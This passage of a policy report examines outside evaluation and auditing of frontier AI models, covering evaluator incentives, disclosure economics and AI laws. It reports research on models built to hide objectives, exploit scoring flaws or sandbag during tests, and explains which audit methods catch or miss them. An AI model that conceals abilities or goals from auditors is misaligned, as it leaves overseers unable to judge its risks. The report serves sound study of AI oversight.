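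Moore and colleagues then tested what causes the bias, using volunteers instead of accountants. Each volunteer adviser first helped either the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately estimated its value, with a bonus for coming close to neutral experts' valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Advisers paid a flat fee gained nothing by favouring their client, yet the payment method made no significant difference to the bias. Afterwards, the advisers admitted that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The experiment shows that bias can persist without a financial incentive, but with only 56 advisers across three payment schemes, it was too small to rule out an effect of money.

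This seems to conflict with the Gujarat result, where new incentives removed most of the false reports. Both results could hold if they concern different faults. An auditor who records a reading without taking it knows this and can stop when honesty pays better, but someone who sincerely misjudges a company's value can't stop so easily. Both faults can occur in AI evaluations. Financial incentives and back-checks should help most with anything a second team can count, such as a benchmark score. For judging whether a developer's argument is convincing, a second opinion from someone with no relationship to the developer would probably help more.

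METR's refusal of payment therefore doesn't settle whether it is biased, and METR doesn't claim that it does. But the comparison is unfair to evaluators in one respect, because the volunteers had started out as advocates for one side, which METR never does. The embedded team at Anthropic is closer to the volunteers' position, since it works for months among the people whose work it judges. A third experiment is mildly reassuring about such contact, because advisers who chatted with their client about hometowns and hobbies were not significantly more biased than those who never met the client. However, they talked for only a few minutes, which is weak evidence about the effect of sharing an office for months.

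### Blind tests with hidden faults

To measure how often honest evaluators miss problems, researchers run auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other people, who don't know what it is, investigate. In an early game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model through an interface. The result shows that people can find a hidden objective when asked to look for one, and it suggests that deeper access helps. But only one team lacked that access, and the others had both the weights and the training data, so the game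 can't show how much each contributed.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a single team of three or four investigators more access halfway through the experiment. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, and METR could not rule it out when it tested o3. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. The team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

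In the first phase the investigators could question the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but not retrain anything. After 160 person-hours they had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones of sandbagging. In the second phase they could also retrain the models, and had 80 more person-hours. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly.

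Retraining on a single worked example of a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs to know how dangerous the model could be, and a test after retraining gives a better estimate of that whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do such training themselves. If a developer neither does it nor lets an evaluator do it, as when METR's team could not fine-tune GPT-4, a low score is much less reassuring.

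The comparison between the phases is imperfect because the same people studied the same five models twice, so they began the second phase with 160 hours of experience. One team and five models are also too few to establish a general success rate. The models' makers were trying to fool the investigators, as a dishonest developer might. A model that developed the habit by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and be harder to catch. If an evaluator made three false accusations like these before a real launch, the developer would have good reason to distrust the evaluator.

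Because human teams were scarce, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped on some of the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that didn't. One internal tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then confessed to faults they didn't have. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having the target model continue many varied pieces of raw text, written by a helper model,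 outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the text itself, it did no better than with chat.

The most successful tools don't require a developer to hand over its model's weights, which it most fears losing. They do require more than a chat window, because the evaluator has to control the format of the model's input and sometimes the first words of its answer. A developer could probably offer this access at little risk to its secrets, which could help in negotiations with evaluators.

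Access to a model's internals may still be valuable, since a better investigator might make better use of it. The investigator here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by late 2026, and it used its tools badly. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have used raw text without the helper, it never tried. Sheshadri and colleagues cite other work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after training, and worked out what the training had been about more accurately than by prompting. An evaluator can do this only if the developer supplies both checkpoints.

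No tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points on the models that hid their behaviour best. More access to the model may therefore do little to expose a well-hidden fault, at least with the tools of early 2026. The benchmark didn't test the other sources that embedded evaluators have, such as training records, staff and logs of internal use. Evaluators who find nothing in a new model before a real launch also don't know whether they missed something, whereas a referee in an auditing game can tell the investigators that they did.

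None of these studies isolates the effect of time. The AI investigator had the same budget in every attempt, and Taylor's team got new tools and extra hours at the same time. The larger token budgets in UK AISI's hacking exercise concerned the model's working time, not the evaluators'. The case for giving evaluators 20 business days instead of four therefore rests mostly on their experience. An auditing game could test it directly by giving similar teams the same model and access for different lengths of time.

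## What theory says about a missing or fearful evaluator

When it emerged that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, outsiders had to decide what the lack of testing suggested about the model. Economists have studied a similar problem since 1981, in which a buyer must decide what to conclude when a seller who could prove a product's quality doesn't disclose it. They have also studied auditors who risk losing a client if they report honestly. Economists can't use these models to determine what any AI company or evaluator does, but the models help identify which facts would matter.

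### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by promising "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven.

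Economists call this process "unravelling". A seller with a full box of 100 apples discloses the number so that buyers don't assume the box is average. That lowers the average among the remaining boxes, which gives the seller with 99 apples a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the empty box. Grossman showed that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data who can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant.

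If this held for AI, a developer confident in its model would invite an evaluator and publish the results, customers would assume the worst of a developer that didn't, and no law would be needed. Grossman concluded much the same about disclosure laws, and argued that where disclosure is free, they can even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits overwhelm buyers with irrelevant detail. This is probably the best theoretical case for keeping outside testing voluntary. But Grossman also wrote that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and advised readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

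### Why developers can stay silent anyway

Outside testing takes time before launch and puts some of a developer's secrets at risk. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of this research by Dranove and Jin (2010), explains that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. In the apple example, suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely and proving the count costs as much as 10 apples are worth. Sellers with fewer than about 20 apples then stay silent, and buyers correctly expect a silent seller's box to hold about 10 on average. A seller with 15 apples would keep only five apples' worth after paying for the proof, but gets 10 apples' worth by staying silent. Buyers can still infer from silence that a box holds relatively few apples, but no longer that it is empty.

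Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have any information. Those with bad news can then hide among those with no news. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives a formula for the share of silent sellers who really know nothing:

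(1 − p) / (1 − p + pG)

Here p is the chance that a seller has information, and G is the share of informed sellers whose news is bad enough to hide. Suppose that proof is free but only half the sellers have counted their apples. Sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 do best by keeping quiet, so G is 0.41 and about 71% of silent sellers really don't know their count. Buyers therefore can't assume the worst about silent sellers, and they pay them for about 41 apples. A seller who has counted 30 is paid for about 11 more than he has.

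AI testing often resembles this second case. When a system card mentions no outside test, readers can't tell whether nobody ran one or one went badly. Knowing that a test had taken place would help, even without the results. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has information.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider managers who stay silent until investors learn of bad news from another source, then release figures showing that things are less bad than investors feared. The release reveals that the managers had the figures all along. Similarly, a developer that responded to an incident by publishing an old outside test would reveal that it already had the results before the incident.

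The argument also assumes that buyers will pay more for any improvement in quality. People who pay to use an AI model may care a lot about whether it writes good code and much less about a flaw that mainly endangers strangers. The argument assumes that sellers know their own quality, but a developer may not know about a flaw until somebody tests for it. Finally, it assumes that buyers can absorb everything they receive. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that publishes a very long system card therefore has much influence over which results most readers notice, even if it leaves nothing out.

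A duty to disclose doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Dranove and Jin report that when information is costly to collect, requiring sellers to disclose it can lead them to collect less. For example, a drug company that has to publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies. A developer that had to publish every outside test might commission fewer tests, unless it also had to test.

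Penalties can also backfire. In Dye's 2015 model, raising the damages a seller owes for withholding information often leads to less disclosure. Buyers expect to collect the damages if the seller is caught, so they pay more for a product whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. The result depends on buyers receiving the money and on expected damages staying below the amount they overpaid. A fine paid to a government would not have this effect.

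### How much an absence should worry the public

The reason for an evaluator's absence matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Of 1,000 releases, 100 have a severe flaw. An evaluator who tests a flawed model detects the flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The table shows what a reader should conclude about a model in different situations, and how many of the 100 flaws outsiders report.

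| Situation | What the reader sees | Chance of a severe flaw | Flaws reported, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tests every model and reports everything | A clean report | 4.3% | 60 |
| Developers openly exclude the evaluator from half of flawed releases and a tenth of sound ones | An exclusion | 36% | 30 |
| The same | A clean report | 2.4% | 30 |
| Developers do the same in secret | No reported flaw | 7.2% | 30 |
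| A government excludes the evaluator from every release | An exclusion | 10% | 0 |
| The evaluator tests every model but reports half of what it detects | A clean report | 7.2% | 30 |

With full testing, the evaluator reports flaws in 60 models and issues clean reports for the other 940. Forty of those 940 (about 4.3%) are flawed, so a clean report cuts the risk of a flaw by more than half but does not eliminate it.

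If developers exclude the evaluator selectively, perhaps using hints from their own tests, the evaluator never tests 50 flawed models and 90 sound ones. About 36% of the excluded models are therefore flawed (50 of 140). Clean reports become more reliable because developers have kept many of the flawed models away from the evaluator. The system would look better to anyone who judged it by its clean reports, even though outsiders now report half as many flaws.

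The 36% figure assumes that developers are five times as likely to exclude an evaluator from a flawed model as from a sound one. If they were only twice as likely, the figure would be about 18%. Nobody has measured the real ratio. A developer that has no idea whether its model is flawed would be equally likely to exclude an evaluator in either case, so its refusal would leave the chance of a flaw at 10%.

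If a government shuts evaluators out of every release, the chance of a flaw also stays at 10%, because readers learn nothing about the particular model from the exclusion. But the public loses the evaluator's reports of all 60 flaws. So it matters whether Washington or Anthropic kept UK AISI away from Mythos 5.1. In the example, a reader who thought an exclusion was equally likely to come from a blanket government policy or a selective developer would put the chance of a flaw at about 23%. This figure applies only to the invented releases. The actual risk of Mythos 5.1 depends on much else, including any tests by American evaluators.

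If a frightened evaluator reports only half of what it detects, 970 models look clean, of which 70, or about 7.2%, are flawed. In this example, the result is the same when developers secretly keep the evaluator out of half the flawed releases, because readers can't tell the models that passed from those that nobody tested. An evaluator's fear may be harder to detect than secret exclusion, since the system card can truthfully state that an outsider tested every model.

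### An evaluator who can lose its access

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, argued that the income an auditor still expects from a client threatens its independence, because the client can take that income away. "Low balling" means bidding below cost for a first audit to win the more profitable ones that follow. DeAngelo argued that this discount does not itself weaken independence, because the auditor has already lost that money whatever it reports. An AI evaluator that accepts no fees has something similar to lose, because a developer can withdraw access to early models, private documents and staff time.

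A simple condition captures the choice. A purely self-interested evaluator reports a damaging finding if

q × C > r × V

where q is the chance that someone later exposes its silence, C is what exposure would cost it, r is the chance that the developer removes it for reporting, and V is the value of its future access.

Suppose future access is worth $10 million to the evaluator, and being exposed for withholding a finding would cost it $20 million in lost donations and clients. It sees a 30% chance of removal if it reports the finding and a 5% chance of exposure if it doesn't. Reporting then has an expected cost of $3 million and silence $1 million, so it stays silent. If a rule makes it hard for the developer to remove an evaluator over a finding, and the chance of removal falls to 5%, the expected cost of reporting drops to $0.5 million and the evaluator reports.

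The rule doesn't have to make removal impossible, but a weak rule may achieve nothing. With these numbers, the evaluator changes its mind only when the chance of removal falls below 10%, so halving it from 30% to 15% would have no effect. Raising the chance of exposure above 15% would also work, even if the chance of removal stayed the same. The Gujarat experiment used random assignment to make removal less likely and back-checks to make exposure more likely.

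The condition also suggests that evaluators will soften their wording more often than they hide facts, because a hidden fact may come out later, but hardly anyone can prove that a sentence should have been harsher. With the chance of exposure close to zero, even a small risk of removal is enough to influence the evaluator's wording. METR's and Redwood's investigators admitted that worry about deterring developers affected their judgement calls, which fits the model but is only weak evidence for it.

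An evaluator that refuses payment can still have a reason to withhold findings. If it sincerely believes that its presence makes future models safer, it may value access more than a consultant values a fee. It could persuade itself to keep quiet about a modest problem now for the chance to catch a worse one next year. The motive would be honourable, but the report would still be less accurate.

The model leaves out ordinary honesty, and many evaluators would presumably report a serious flaw whatever the consequences for themselves. It also leaves out the unnoticed bias that Moore and colleagues studied, and making removal harder would do little to reduce that bias.

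### When reputation and rivals keep evaluators honest

Defenders of auditors reply that a reputation for honesty is the main thing an auditor sells, so being exposed as dishonest costs an auditor far more than any one client is worth. They can cite Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain that went bankrupt in 1992. Its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had failed to detect manipulations that overstated earnings by $985 million over three years. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a jury unanimously found the firm liable to a group of investors on fraud charges.

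*Does Size Matter?* (2000) found evidence for this reply in how audit offices treat their largest clients. Among companies that might be in financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger clients might not survive. They also seemed to leave larger clients less room to manage their reported earnings. If fear of losing income dominated, auditors should have been most lenient with their largest clients. The paper attributes the results to auditors protecting their reputations, presumably because a mistake about a large client does more damage.

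*How Independent Are the Independent Auditors* examined 1,800 audits of 600 companies by the eight biggest American accounting firms between 1971 and 1973. Auditors expressed a substantive reservation about the accounts in 14% of the audits, yet the companies changed auditors only 23 times, mostly because growing companies moved from small firms to big ones. Counting changes, however, misses companies that stayed with a lenient auditor.

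Reputation works less well in other markets. Dranove and Jin describe research on car emissions inspectors, who may pass a failing car because a reputation for leniency attracts customers. In theoretical work on credit ratings, reputation keeps an agency honest only if much of its income comes from rating simple assets, and agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value. It can also take years to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one, and in the meantime a certifier can profit from a reputation it no longer deserves.

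The strength of the reputation argument therefore depends on whose opinion the evaluator needs. The argument is fairly strong for METR, which relies on donations and on the respect of other researchers, who would probably punish a cover-up severely. It is weaker for a commercial tester whose customers are the developers. But losing access to one developer would hurt even METR more than losing one client hurts a large accounting firm, because a handful of companies control nearly all the access worth having.

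Rival evaluators can help by checking each other's work, but only if the developer can't choose which report to publish. Suppose, in the earlier example, that two evaluators test every model and miss flaws independently of each other. If both must publish, two clean reports lower the chance of a flaw to about 1.7%. If the developer can publish one clean report and hide a bad one, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is about 6.6%, higher than the 4.3% with a single evaluator, even though both evaluators are honest. Dranove and Jin note that shopping around is a particular danger when outsiders can't see which certifiers a seller has approached.

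Concern for reputation could also deter developers from dismissing an evaluator after a bad finding, since the public might reasonably suspect a developer that did so. But this works only if the public knows about the dismissal. A company that used the option to leave METR's Frontier Risk Report silently would not have faced that suspicion.

The pressure on an evaluator to report accurately also depends on the subject of the finding. If an evaluator understates what a model can do, other researchers can test the model once it is public and may expose the error within weeks. Few outsiders can check a finding about training records or about how a company uses its models internally. An embedded evaluator may be the only outsider who has seen the evidence, so it doesn't face much pressure to report from rivals or from concern for its reputation. Its willingness to report then depends more on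 its own honesty and on how easily the developer can remove it.

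## Laws and public pledges that call for outside assessment

None of the main European or American laws on frontier AI requires a developer to wait for an outside evaluator before releasing a model. The European Commission can require developers to let it examine a model, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The other laws mostly require developers to disclose what they did, and the best-known American pledge is not legally binding.

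### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but lets them do this work themselves. Article 92 also allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. The Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert.

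The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. It may demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

A developer therefore cannot lawfully turn these evaluators away, which is rare in this field. But Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to use this power or to publish what its experts find, and developers can launch a model without waiting for an evaluation. The power is better suited to investigating models already in use than to catching faults before launch.

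The code of practice that accompanies the Act does more for pre-release testing. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for the most serious risks. They also commit to giving evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the code gives 20 business days as an example. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process.
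- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one.

Each exception is reasonable in isolation. Repeating a full outside test for a minor update would waste scarce time, and a developer can't hire an evaluator if none is available. But the developer first judges for itself whether its new model is similar enough to an old one, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic about comparable judgements. The shortage of evaluators could also make the second exception easy to qualify for, though a developer that uses it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

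Signatories send the Commission a report on each model that includes any outside evaluations or explains why an exception applied. They have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to manage the risks. A developer can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026, according to the legislature's summary. The state's attorney general could have read the auditor's full report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

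SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though they can lawfully report that none were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works in much the same way. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both as laws under which developers assess themselves and disclose the results.

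An early version of the New York bill appears to have required a yearly independent audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the legislature passed the bill in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

Two other California bills concern assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. An early draft published by the California Legislature required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and required the agency to publish information about those auditors. Anyone could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor, and the agency would keep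 the reports for ten years after the auditor left the register. These rules would help developers avoid bad auditors, but developers would still not be required to hire a good one.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

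The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The rule would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a firm with a joint business like the one Accenture has with Anthropic.

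The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main duties, such as publishing a framework, following it and making the required disclosures. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls but does not have to test any models. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore get a clean report even if its models were dangerous.

The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause refers only to "materials", so a developer might argue that the auditor has no right to interview staff or use a model.

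Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. The Illinois government also receives a redacted copy. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the unredacted report, but no Illinois official has a clear right to read it. If the developer redacted an auditor's most serious finding, the Illinois attorney general would have only the developer's description of the redaction to rely on.

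Yearly audits are also too infrequent for the pace of releases, so an auditor would review most launches months afterward. At release, Illinois requires the same disclosure about outside evaluators' involvement as California does, and a developer that used none can launch as long as it says so.

The Act could still cover some skipped tests indirectly, because it penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. If a company promised 20 days of outside testing in its framework and allowed only four, the attorney general could take it to court. But this gives developers a reason to avoid such specific promises. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

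Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit is probably the bigger deterrent.

Under one small provision, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can't claim that an outside test would force it to publish its release documents early.

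### Whistleblowers who talk to evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in the autumn, and two of them believed they had lost their jobs over contact with evaluators. The new state laws do little for people in that position.

Illinois forbids developers to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The protection covers only reports to the state's emergency management agency, its attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. California's list is similar. Neither list includes outside evaluators or auditors, even those invited by the developer. An employee who told METR about a disabled monitor would not be protected under either list, but might be if they told the attorney general.

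Both laws also define a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed the disabled monitor would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which Illinois preserves.

The states differ in what covered employees can do after retaliation. In California, they can sue the company, seek an injunction and recover legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois Act creates no right to sue, but it amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against people who report violations of the Act in good faith. Both states require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who made the report and quarterly summaries for the company's officers and directors. New York's law has no whistleblower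 provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Evaluators are usually not employees, so these provisions don't protect them either. In Illinois, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but the Act doesn't expressly release evaluators from non-disclosure agreements so they can report one. A cancelled or shortened test would not count as such an incident. Adding auditors that developers are legally required to hire to the list of protected recipients would be a small change and would make those audits considerably more useful.

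### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go much further than any state has. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It went to two House committees on 23 July and had moved no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its work continuously and report at least every six months.

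The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and whether the developer follows its own rules. It would have timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally. Any confidentiality rules the developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect its secrets.

The bill would make it harder to narrow or suppress an assessment in several ways:

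- The verifier has to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information.
- It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one.
- It has seven days to file a new report if it decides that an earlier reassuring conclusion no longer holds.
- The government can read the unredacted report, and it can review a redaction in the public version that an official thinks too broad.

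Breaking the rules on access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Otherwise, even this bill would let a developer release a new model without waiting for the verifier's opinion.

The bill also gives the government considerable influence over who does the assessing. A Commerce Department official would grant and revoke verifiers' licences, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the department had licensed one with spare capacity. An administration that disliked outside assessment could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. This is a realistic concern, because in the past year the department's own testing centre had to stop publishing its findings.

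Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law, and that the threat of losing a licence holds verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. Honest verifiers might not do the work without this protection, but the protection removes the kind of liability that Coopers & Lybrand faced over Phar-Mor. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

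OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The sponsors also want a single national standard instead of differing state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill could therefore replace the Illinois audit, which would be a loss only if Congress weakened the federal version before passing it.

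### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and a committee of independent board members to oversee it all.

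The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's single clause on outside assessment, which says companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a control works as intended without assessing whether the intended protection is adequate. The clause sets no deadline and no minimum access. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish anything. A signatory could hire an auditor after a launch, keep the report secret and replace the auditor the following year without breaking the pledge.

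Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also sets no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". A regulator might conceivably treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but the wording is so loose that a breach would be hard to prove. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

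The accord may still have some effect, because all six companies have now publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, which will make it awkward for any of them to argue the opposite before Congress. But the accord can't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules require an audit at least as strict.

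Florida has asked a court to require safety standards approved by a third party. Unlike the accord, a court order would be enforceable, but it would normally bind only the companies in the case. Approving a company's standards is also a different task from testing its models.

### Should audits be mandatory?

The best argument for a legal duty to allow outside assessment is that voluntary access is least reliable when the public needs it most, because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Disclosure theory gives several reasons why customers may not punish a refusal. A duty would also help careful developers, who would no longer lose ground to rivals that don't wait for an auditor. Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that companies "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in".

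Cost is a weak objection for companies this large. Even the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act applies only to firms that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The risk to trade secrets and the demands on senior engineers' time are bigger concerns than the auditor's fee, but the on-site review rules in Illinois address much of the trade-secret risk.

The shortage of auditors is a better objection. Giving each of the six companies that signed the accord a team the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people, possibly more than METR's whole staff. If a law required audits before there were enough people to do them, developers would probably hire auditing firms that don't know much about AI, or firms that already sell them other services. Strict rules on independence would make the shortage worse.

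A guaranteed market would, however, attract people to the field. Illinois allows about eighteen months between the signing of its law and the first audits, and the FRONTIER Act makes its larger duty depend on whether a verifier has spare capacity. The shortage is therefore a good reason to phase the duty in and start with narrow questions, but not to abandon it. In the meantime, compliance work could draw good evaluators away from the deeper investigations they now do voluntarily.

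Critics also disagree about what auditors would do wrong. Some fear that auditors would give false reassurance by only confirming that the right documents exist, while others fear that they would have too much discretion. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois senators that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in an early version would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could be an auditor, and Curran became a co-sponsor later that month.

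It is hard to address both fears at once. Verifiers can judge fairly objectively whether a company followed its own framework, but the answer may reveal little about danger. The FRONTIER Act's test, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, is more useful, but two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the result. A sensible law would probably call for both assessments and treat the second as a reasoned opinion rather than a measurement.

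The case for requiring outside audits is stronger than the case against it, at least for the largest developers. But the Gujarat experiment gives reason to doubt that a requirement alone would achieve much, since the plants there were already legally required to hire auditors. Under the Illinois law, as under Gujarat's old system, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody has to repeat the auditor's work.

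### How the texts would have applied to three removals

Three cases from 2026 show how much each law or pledge would have helped: SecureBio's four-day test of GPT-6 Astra, the limited scope that Apollo complained about at OpenAI, and the White House's request to withhold new models from UK AISI.

Even if each text had been in force and had covered the company, none would have stopped the White House from making its request, because they regulate developers, not governments. Most would also have let a developer comply with the request, because they would have allowed a test by another evaluator or no outside test at all. The European Commission could have demanded access for its own experts, but not for UK AISI, and a developer might then have had to choose between displeasing the US government and paying an EU fine.

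| Text | Four-day test | Scope narrowed to one model's training | Government request to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Not prevented; the Commission could run a longer test of its own | Not prevented; the Commission could demand wider access for its own experts | Not prevented; the Commission could insist on its own access |
| EU code of practice | Probably prevented for a signatory, unless an exception applied | Perhaps prevented, if the limit made access inadequate for a required evaluation | Neither, if another qualified evaluator did the work |
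| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Outside involvement disclosed, but not necessarily the number of days | Probably neither | Neither |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (bills as drafted) | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Neither, unless the developer had promised more time in its safety plan | Neither for a voluntary assessment | Neither |
| Illinois SB 315 | Exposed up to a year later, if the developer had promised more time in its framework | Exposed only if it broke the framework | Neither |
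| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Exposed if the tester was the licensed verifier; no help to a voluntary tester such as SecureBio | Exposed and punishable if Apollo was the licensed verifier and needed the access | Neither; the same government would license the verifiers |
| White House Accord | Neither | Neither | Neither |

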